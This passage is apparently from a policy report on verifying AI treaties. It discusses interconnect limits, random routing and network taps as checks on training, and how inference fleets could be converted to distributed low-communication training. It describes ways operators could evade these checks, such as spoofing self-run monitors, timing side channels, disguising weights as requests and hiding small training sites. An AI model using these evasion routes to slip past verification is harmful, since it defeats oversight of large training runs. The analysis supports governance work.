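The most serious weakness is that the operator's own computers run the monitor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" because the operator could report false numbers. The monitor also watches only the main network connection and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a separate management network. They see the software mainly as a way for companies to build confidence voluntarily within one country, and estimate that an engineering team could install it in a couple of person-weeks.

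The limiter could run on special hardware instead of in the operator's main software. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that limits each server tray's bandwidth with a DPU, a network card with its own processor. A verifier would still need to know that the operator had not altered the card and that no other cable ran out of the tray.

### Adding a random router

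Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, published in August 2026, describes a design for entire data centers. Lucid, which works on verification tools, has not yet built it. Each pod is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion weights, the size Lucid assumes for current frontier models. A device at the pod's boundary limits traffic to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute.

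That is 1,000 times the limit in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Lucid estimates that a pod reading prompts at full speed would take in 5–6 MB/s of text, including the packaging that web services add. Requests full of images could raise that to 30–60 MB/s. A limit of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, is at least twice what even these requests need.

To make up for the looser limit, the design adds a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot contact each other directly. These restrictions should not affect ordinary requests, which any pod can answer, but they obstruct training that depends on sending data to a particular pod.

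Lucid's example is a model ten times the size of frontier models, with 60 trillion weights. At eight bytes per weight, its training state is 480 terabytes. A pod has 30.5 terabytes of fast memory, so the developer would have to split the model into 16 stages on different pods. Each token would cross between stages 30 times, 15 forward and 15 back. Since the router picks pods at random, only about one delivery in 16 would reach a pod with the right stage.

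The slowdown is then

(normal speed × crossings per token × bytes per crossing) ÷ (limit × share of useful deliveries).

In this example, a pod normally runs at 12,000 tokens per second, and each crossing carries about 8,000 bytes after fourfold compression. The slowdown is therefore (12,000 × 30 × 8,000) ÷ (125,000,000 ÷ 16), or about 370 times, which Lucid rounds down to at least 350.

An AI model produced this analysis for Lucid, and nobody has tested it on hardware. It appears to overstate the normal speed by a factor of two, because it uses NVIDIA's peak for sparse arithmetic, which skips half the multiplications and which developers do not normally use in training. With the ordinary peak, the slowdown would be about 185 times. With either peak, a run of 10²⁷ operations under the limit would occupy 10,000 pods, or 720,000 GPUs, for about four years, because the network determines how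 long the run takes.

That estimate depends heavily on which pods share a router. If the operator could put all the pods with the same stage behind one router, every delivery would be useful, and the same 10,000 pods could finish in a little over three months. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. To sort the pods again after each reshuffle, an operator would have to move 14 to 30 terabytes into each one, which would take 30 to 70 hours at 1 Gb/s.

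The protection is also weaker for smaller models. A model only twice the size of a frontier model would need four stages instead of 16, and about one delivery in three would reach a useful pod. If the number of weights active for each token shrinks in proportion and nothing else changes, the formula gives a slowdown about a fifth as large. Lucid does not claim to prevent the training of models that fit within a single pod.

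The company plans to build a prototype and have people try to defeat it. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a wider project to find out which combinations of verification tools withstand attack, and at what cost.

### Checking what passes through the links

Interconnect limits restrict how much data passes through a link, whatever the data contains. A network tap copies the traffic so that a verifier can check the contents later. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, April 2026) proposes taps that record the time and a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. The operator keeps the data, so the verifier learns nothing confidential from the hashes.

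The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure group of computers, which check the hash and may rerun the computation the operator declared. If the operator claims that a pod was serving a certain model, the rerun should produce the same or very nearly the same answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing such taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster.

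Cankaya estimates the cost of taps at three places in a data center.

| Where the taps go | What they record | Share of the data center's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Requests, answers and operators' commands | About 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, model weights and checkpoints | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links of the back-end network | Gradients, cached context and expert traffic | 0.2% to 1.5% |

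The links to the outside are cheap to tap because they carry little traffic. In Cankaya's example, 256 GPUs write 385,000 tokens per second. A typical web service wraps each token in about 250 bytes of labels, so these GPUs send out about 96 MB/s. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. Equipment to tap 100 times that traffic would cost about $885,000, compared with an estimated $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1.

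The labels also matter for interconnect limits. At the same rate, a 72-GPU pod would send 27 MB/s, which is well within Lucid's limit but 27 times the cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Under the tighter cap, an operator would have to send tokens out of the pod without labels and add the labels elsewhere.

Back-end traffic is much too heavy to record in full. Cankaya suggests putting an optical splitter, which diverts a little of the light, on every link between 256-GPU groups. An optical switch would then connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. This would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price. An operator could not predict which link the recorder would sample, and a captured set of gradients would be hard to explain at a site that claimed only to serve users.

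Splitters do not work on the copper cables inside racks, however. Tapping these would require the makers of switches or signal-boosting chips to modify their products. Taps placed only on the links between Google's TPU pods could also miss training. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one pod without any gradients passing a tap. Interconnect limits would fail at such a site for the same reason unless the operator first broke up the pods.

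An operator could also hide messages in the timing of data or in the technical information attached to it. Cankaya proposes taps that briefly delay data and rewrite this information, and roughly estimates that 100 bits per second could still get through. That is one ten-thousandth of even the 1 Mb/s limit, but nobody has checked the estimate in a real data center. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds other safeguards, including repeated recomputation on different machines and periodic wiping of the chips' memory.

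Taps with recomputation could reveal training that an interconnect limit would miss, but they require much more trust between the parties, because the secure computers need access to the model's weights and to users' requests. GPUs also do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a computation. Lucid therefore presents its own design as a first phase that could be ready sooner, with recomputation to follow.

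### Loading weights and updating models

Even in normal use, a serving pod occasionally has to receive far more data than text traffic alone. The table shows how three proposed limits would affect a 72-chip pod with a 671-billion-weight model, based on the traffic estimates from earlier sections. The reinforcement learning update contains only the weights that have changed.

| Limit | Share of text traffic it could carry | Time to load the model | Time to receive one reinforcement learning update |
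|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 9% | 124 days | 3 days |
| 1 MB/s | 69% | 16 days | 9 hours |
| 1 Gb/s | All | 3 hours | 4 minutes |

A pod under either of the tighter limits would need an exception for loading. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting each pod use its fast links briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. If data could flow both ways, a developer could also use these periods to combine gradients. But at the speed of Meta's Llama run, that would allow an exchange only once every 28,000 training steps or so, compared with once every 500 in the DiLoCo experiment. Allowing data only into the pod would prevent even this, because the pod could not send out its gradients.

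Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first loading the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, to confirm that they belong to an approved model. This check would also prevent an operator from using the exception to deliver new weights during reinforcement learning.

At 1 Gb/s no exception is necessary, but the limit does little to obstruct reinforcement learning. A developer could train a model at an undeclared site and use capped pods to generate the attempts it learns from. A pod could receive a compact update every four minutes, and the attempts it sends back are mostly text. Random routing would do little to prevent this, because every pod needs the same update and it doesn't matter which one receives a given piece first. The developer would have to disguise the weights as requests and run software in the pods to unpack them. Recomputing the pods' answers could expose this, because the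 answers would not come from the declared model.

Reinforcement learning can also take place entirely within a pod if the model and its training state fit, and the cap on link speed then has no effect. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ operations and training runs in general to 10²⁴. At 40% of their ordinary 8-bit peak, 72 GB200s could reach the first limit in about eight days and the second in about 80, so capping the links of pods this large could not enforce either one. Smaller pods would take longer to reach the limits, but they could not serve the largest models efficiently.

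### What operators would have to change

AI agents pose a different problem because they may search the web, run a program or read a file many times during one task. If the pod could open its own internet connections, an operator could use them to get around the router. Under Lucid's design, the model would instead write out a request for a tool. Software outside the pod would run the tool and send the result back through the router as a new request.

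The new request would probably arrive at a different pod, which would not have the cached context and would have to read the whole conversation again. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, makes 50 requests to the model and adds 2,000 tokens before each request after the first. The pods would read 108,000 tokens in total with a cache and 2.95 million without one, or 27 times as many. Text is small enough that this would still fit within a 1 Gb/s limit, but the extra reading would take up computing time that the operator could otherwise sell. Lucid acknowledges that random routing may reduce performance and says the effect needs more research.

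Operators that process prompts and generate answers on separate machines would have to put both kinds of machine in the same pod. In the earlier example, a group processing prompts for DeepSeek-V3 sent out 51 GB/s of cached context, about 400 times Lucid's limit. A pod that held one of DeepSeek's units for prompts and one for answers would need 176 GPUs. A verifier would have to either allow a larger pod, with more room for training, or ask the operator to reorganize its service.

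Lucid expects text generation, classification and similar services to need only modest changes. Work that requires programmers to install software, inspect a running model or read directly from a database would be much harder to move. Fine-tuning and research across several pods would need a site without the limits, and verifiers would have to monitor that site by other means. A company that does both kinds of work could therefore cap only part of its fleet, and could no longer move chips quickly from serving users to research when demand falls at night.

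## Whether inference fleets could be converted to frontier training

Most inference sites have no cap on their links, and an agreement that restricted only training would leave them running. This matters more the easier it would be to turn them into a training cluster. The operator would have to fit the model's training state into groups of chips with fast links, then synchronize the groups' weights over whatever network joins them. Since 2023, new training methods have made a slow network much less of an obstacle.

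### Training with rare exchanges

Ordinary data parallelism is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-weight model this way over home internet connections that upload at 60 Mb/s would take 5,000 years, because each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to send.

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, makes exchanges rare. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it and its successors at Google. One round has four steps:

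1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, and the groups average the differences: Δ = average of (starting weights − weights after H steps).
4. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting weights. All groups continue from the result.

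The outer optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. This gives much better models than averaging the groups' weights. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality.

Basic DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. Google's latest version has 24 fragments and sends one per step, so each part of the model crosses the network once every 24 steps. The chips keep computing during each exchange and take in the merged fragment two steps later. This steady flow would largely remove the bursts that trigger Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm.

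Groups can also compress what they send. When Douillard and colleagues cut each number they sent from 16 bits to 4 while training a 2-billion-weight model, the model's error on unseen text rose by only 0.09%, but with 2 bits it rose by 32%. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compress further in *Covenant-72B*, using a method called SparseLoCo. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, with 2 bits for each change's value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per weight, about 1/146 of a 32-bit exchange. Each group keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to its next update, which is called error feedback.

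In Google's latest version, groups no longer wait for each other. A program on ordinary processors merges updates from whichever groups are ready, after a short grace period for the slower ones, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others keep training. The researchers simulated the failures expected among 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year. Eight separate groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that drops failed machines and continues.

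Training in separate groups is less efficient because the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Drawing on earlier Google experiments, Epoch AI estimates that eight groups need 1.5 times as much compute as one to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 groups would need six times as much as a single cluster. Douillard and colleagues found a smaller penalty. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well as conventionally trained ones, although a 2-billion-weight model did slightly worse with 16. *SPICE* (2026) reports that exchanging fewer numbers with more partners limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

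### Splitting a model across slow links

DiLoCo requires each group to hold a full copy of the model and its training state. If the groups are too small for this, an operator can give each one a single pipeline stage instead. SWARM, a 2023 method, does this on unreliable machines. A machine that finishes its stage passes the result to any available machine that holds the next stage, and the system reassigns machines when some drop out. Lucid Computing cites a demonstration in which SWARM trained a model with a billion shared weights on low-end cloud GPUs joined by links of under 200 Mb/s.

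Pipelines suit large models better than small ones. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between stages but quadruples the arithmetic, so the links carry half as much data per operation.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the largest public test. They split Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-weight model, into seven stages and trained it on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs connected over the internet. The system compressed the data sent between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same stage averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, yet the model came close to the quality of a centrally trained one.

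### The record so far

The table compares four runs. The totals for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B follow from the formula 6 × P × D.

| Run | Weights | Machines | Links | Efficiency | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers of 8 H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 servers of 8 B200s | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | Computing 94.5% of the time | 4.8 × 10²³ |
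| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 8 groups of TPUs in four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | About the same speed as at one site | Not published |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines | Internet | 63% of the tokens per unit of computing on H100s | 2.6 × 10²² |

INTELLECT-1 trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges that took 8.3 minutes each. Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, reportedly trained for 20 minutes between exchanges that took 70 seconds, but its published link speeds are too slow for that. A compressed update for 72 billion weights is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at the published 110 Mb/s, and downloading the other participants' updates would take another ten minutes. The link speeds and the exchange time roughly agree if the published speeds were limits for each GPU, which would give a server about 4 Gb/s for downloads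 and 0.9 Gb/s for uploads.

Covenant-72B is a capable model for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as much text. The comparison is loose because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and used different data. Training over the internet also doesn't guarantee a capable model. An early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model trained that way, scored 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

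Google's test used the kind of connection that already exists between data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that it ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. Spreading the groups across the country hardly slowed them, which is better evidence than the speed comparison.

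All these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* imply that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that has continued, frontier runs at the end of 2026 use closer to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

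Volunteer training networks lag behind frontier data centers more because they gather too few chips than because their links are slow. An operator with a large inference fleet already has the chips. In December 2025, the network that trained Covenant-72B performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, roughly 1/300 of what a frontier data center could do. Six or seven of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, with 72 GPUs each, could match that network at 40% of their 8-bit peak. Epoch AI doubts that such networks will catch up this decade, but expects bandwidth to be a lesser problem than the number of chips.

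### The memory test

Lucid puts the fast GPU memory of a GB200 rack at 13.5 terabytes. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to hold the training state of a model with about 0.8 trillion weights. Developers can reduce the state to about 8 bytes per weight by storing numbers at lower precision, which raises the limit to 1.7 trillion. Both limits are slightly too high because training also needs memory for intermediate results.

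The same rack can serve the 6-trillion-weight model in Lucid's design, because the model fills less than half of that memory at one byte per weight. Training the model takes 48 to 96 terabytes, or four to eight racks. Moving part of the training state to the memory of the racks' ordinary processors would reduce this to two to four racks, but the software would have to keep moving data back and forth.

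Older fleets run into this limit sooner. Eight B200s have 1.44 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model of 90 to 180 billion weights. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion, was close to the largest model that its servers could train at 16 bytes per weight. A fleet of separate eight-GPU servers would need pipelines to train a model near frontier size.

Rack-scale systems have made the memory requirement easier to meet. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open project that began training a mixture-of-experts model in August. The model has 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 GB200 racks and was expected to take about three months and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That computation is more than five times what was used to train Covenant-72B, yet 11 racks would make only a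 modest inference site. At 16 bytes per weight, the model's training state would fit in the memory of one rack.

### The bandwidth test

The earlier formula for gradient traffic, P × b ÷ T, also gives the average rate when updates are infrequent, with T as the time between exchanges. If a rack trains a 671-billion-weight model and sends one byte per weight every 1,000 seconds, it needs an average of 5.4 Gb/s. A ring all-reduce among many racks almost doubles that to nearly 11 Gb/s. Epoch AI counts 72 Ethernet ports of 400 Gb/s on a GB200 rack, or 28.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), about 2,700 times what the all-reduce needs.

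The 1,000-second interval is the weakest assumption because adding racks shortens each training step. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, so a rack running at 40% of its 8-bit peak could process about 650,000 tokens per second. If 60 racks shared batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek used, each step would take 1.6 seconds. An interval of 1,000 seconds would then contain more than 600 steps, which is more than the 500 used in the original DiLoCo experiments. Exchanging updates every 100 steps would be safer but would take about 33 Gb/s per rack, or almost 67 Gb/s with the ring. A network within a building could easily carry that traffic, but carrying it between cities would be expensive.

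A 6-trillion-weight model also needs links between the racks that share one copy. Lucid assumes that 400 billion of its weights are active for each token, so each rack adds enough computing power for 60,000 tokens per second, and a group of four would process 240,000. If each token carries 33 kilobytes from one pipeline stage to the next, as in Llama 3.1 405B, the link between neighboring racks needs 63 Gb/s in each direction. In a group of eight, each link needs 126 Gb/s. A rack in the middle of the pipeline has two neighbors, so it needs twice as much bandwidth.

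These rates are far below what a rack's ports can carry but well above what an ordinary internet connection can. Compression like that in *Agora* would reduce them to a few gigabits per second, but nobody has shown that it works for a model with trillions of weights.

### Three kinds of fleet

Suppose an operator wants to train the 6-trillion-weight model on 40 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit throughput, 80 racks would need about 100 days. The racks would be split into 10 to 20 groups, each holding one copy of the model. With 10-second steps, the batch size would be a reasonable 48 million tokens.

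The table compares three ways the racks might be connected. Ordinary training sends 16-bit gradients at every step. The Ethernet fleet sends one-byte updates every 1,000 seconds, and the distant sites send 4-bit updates.

| Fleet | Capacity | Ordinary training | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks on a full back-end network | 28.8 Tb/s per rack | Needs 2.4–4.8 Tb/s per rack | Unnecessary |
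| Racks on ordinary Ethernet | 400 Gb/s per rack | One to two minutes of traffic per 10-second step | Needs 150–260 Gb/s per rack |
| Ten distant sites of eight racks | 10 Gb/s per site | Almost five hours of traffic per step | One exchange about every 70 minutes |

An inference fleet with a full back-end network needs no rewiring or special training method for frontier training. Even sevenfold oversubscription at the top of the network would leave about 4 Tb/s per rack, enough for groups of eight but slightly too little for groups of four. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on pretraining a model of about a trillion weights on shared public machines, where interconnect bottlenecks had made such training seem infeasible. If that is possible on machines built for many users, it should be easier on a private fleet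 with a good network.

The Ethernet fleet could not train efficiently in the ordinary way, but its network could carry both the pipeline traffic and the infrequent updates. The assumed 400 Gb/s per rack is deliberately low. Each rack has 18 compute trays, and if each tray had the 200 Gb/s front-end connection of a server in the AMD cluster, the rack would have 3.6 Tb/s. The main drawback would be the extra computing required. By Epoch AI's rule, training with 10 to 20 separate groups would take 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing, so the run would last 160 to 180 days.

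The distant sites would face a similar penalty, with less margin. With 10-second steps, an exchange every 70 minutes means about 430 local steps, just inside the range the original DiLoCo experiments tested. A leased 100 Gb/s connection would allow an exchange every 43 steps. Each site would draw about 1.6 MW by Epoch AI's allowance for a rack and its cooling, far below the 10 MW at which satellite detection is reliable. Single-rack sites would be even easier to hide, but each could hold only one or two stages of the 6-trillion-weight model, so they are better suited to models of up to about a trillion weights.

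A run of 10²⁷ operations would need 800 racks for 100 days, and keeping steps at 10 seconds would mean batches of 480 million tokens, nearly eight times DeepSeek's largest. A model learns less per token from very large batches, although the useful batch size grows with the amount of training data. With 100 to 200 separate groups, the extra computing would be 2.5 to 2.8 times by the same rule. An Ethernet fleet with ten times as many racks would therefore do much less than ten times as much useful training.

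### Parts and time to rewire

An operator could instead add a full-speed back-end network to the Ethernet fleet. By the counts used earlier for purchases, a three-layer network for 5,760 GPUs needs about 450 64-port switches and 34,560 transceivers. For low-communication training, a separate network with one 400 Gb/s link per rack would need only five switches and about 320 transceivers, and the existing front-end network might be enough without it. An observer watching for hundreds of new switches could therefore miss a conversion to low-communication training.

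No public record shows how long such work takes. The full network has about 17,000 links. If each technician can install and test 50 a day, a rate assumed only for illustration, 20 technicians would finish in about 17 days. Getting the parts could take longer while optics are scarce. Converting racks bought without back-end adapters would take longer still.

Linking distant sites for ordinary training requires construction, but the network costs far less than the sites. Epoch AI designed one for 23 American sites totaling 10 gigawatts, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. It would carry 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, enough to exchange the gradients of a 72-trillion-weight model in about 0.2 seconds. The fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers and $150 billion for the racks. Permits would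 be harder to obtain than funding. Epoch AI also mentions a smaller demonstration in which NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

### Chips made for inference

A fleet would be much harder to convert if its chips could not train at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the tools that governments would need to start developing early, so they were not ready when the report appeared. Such chips are hard to design because training consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as inference. A chip with one model's weights permanently built in would be a safe choice, but it could serve only that model.

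Chips that merely favor inference, such as NVIDIA's H20, offer weaker protection. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 123,000 H20s at the efficiency assumed earlier, compared with 18,500 H100s. Conversion would therefore be expensive, but a large enough operator could accept the cost.

### Using the fleet without converting it

Reinforcement learning needs large amounts of inference, so an inference fleet can contribute to training without modification. Generating attempts at a task takes more GPU time than learning from them, because a model produces one token at a time and much of that time is spent on memory access. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the GPUs generating attempts may use weights that are two to five steps out of date, which gives new weights time to arrive over slow links.

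INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralized run of this kind as of December 2025, used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. The generators did four times as much computing as the machines that trained on their output, partly because the software discarded any set of attempts that all scored the same, since equal scores gave no indication of which attempts to prefer.

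At that ratio, an operator with 80 inference racks would need about 20 racks' worth of training machines, but the fleet would not need a new network. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, so it wouldn't replace pretraining, but it could make a model considerably more capable. The same fleet could also generate synthetic text for a later pretraining run elsewhere. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a future 10-gigawatt cluster to go to these two uses. A rule that treats inference fleets as harmless would not account for them, though neither requires converting any racks.

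### The case that conversion is practical

Rack-scale systems have removed what used to be the main hardware obstacle to converting inference fleets. A current rack can hold the training state of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and low-communication methods need less than 1% of the bandwidth its ports provide. Small organizations can also manage the engineering. Marin had only ten full-time staff at the time of its 535-billion-weight run, and Hall said it was going "almost boringly well" a couple of weeks in.

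Fleets with mixed chips are usable too. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of TPU whose speeds differed by 18% and added another 10% of artificial variation. They let each group of chips proceed without waiting for the others, which kept all the chips busy and matched the quality of a run in which every group waited for the slowest.

An operator may not need to take the fleet out of service. The same researchers simulated a training run that borrowed extra chips during a daily lull in demand. Twice as many groups of chips were available for half of the computing, and the run finished in 75% of the usual time, the shortest possible, with no clear loss of quality. Conventional training took 2% longer with the extra chips than without them, because moving the model to the new machines and exchanging gradients took more time than the chips saved. The model had only 2 billion weights.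 But inference fleets have quiet hours, and DeepSeek already uses its own for research and training.

### The case that it is not

Nobody has trained a frontier model this way. The largest low-communication run had 72 billion weights, and Google's published comparisons of quality go up to only 9 billion weights for dense models and 3.8 billion active weights for mixtures of experts. The 6-trillion-weight example combines pipelines between racks, rare updates and large batches, and no public test has tried that combination near that size. Small losses in quality could add up, and a developer might discover them only after months of training.

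This is a strong objection for the distant sites, where the example already uses nearly all of the tested range. It is weaker for the Ethernet fleet, which has enough spare bandwidth to exchange updates several times as often if quality suffers. It doesn't apply to a fleet with a full back-end network, which can use methods that developers have already proved at the frontier.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses when they can get the power, since long links add points of failure and make the software more complicated. That is good evidence about companies free to build where they like, but weaker evidence about a government trying to evade a treaty, which might accept a training run that takes twice as long if it is harder to find.

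The most visible cost of conversion is the lost inference service. At Lucid's $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, using 80 racks for 100 days would cost $28 million to $55 million, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would cost ten times as much before any loss of efficiency. A state could afford either, but a company would also have to explain to its customers why so much capacity had disappeared, unless the racks were spare or were used for training only when demand was low.
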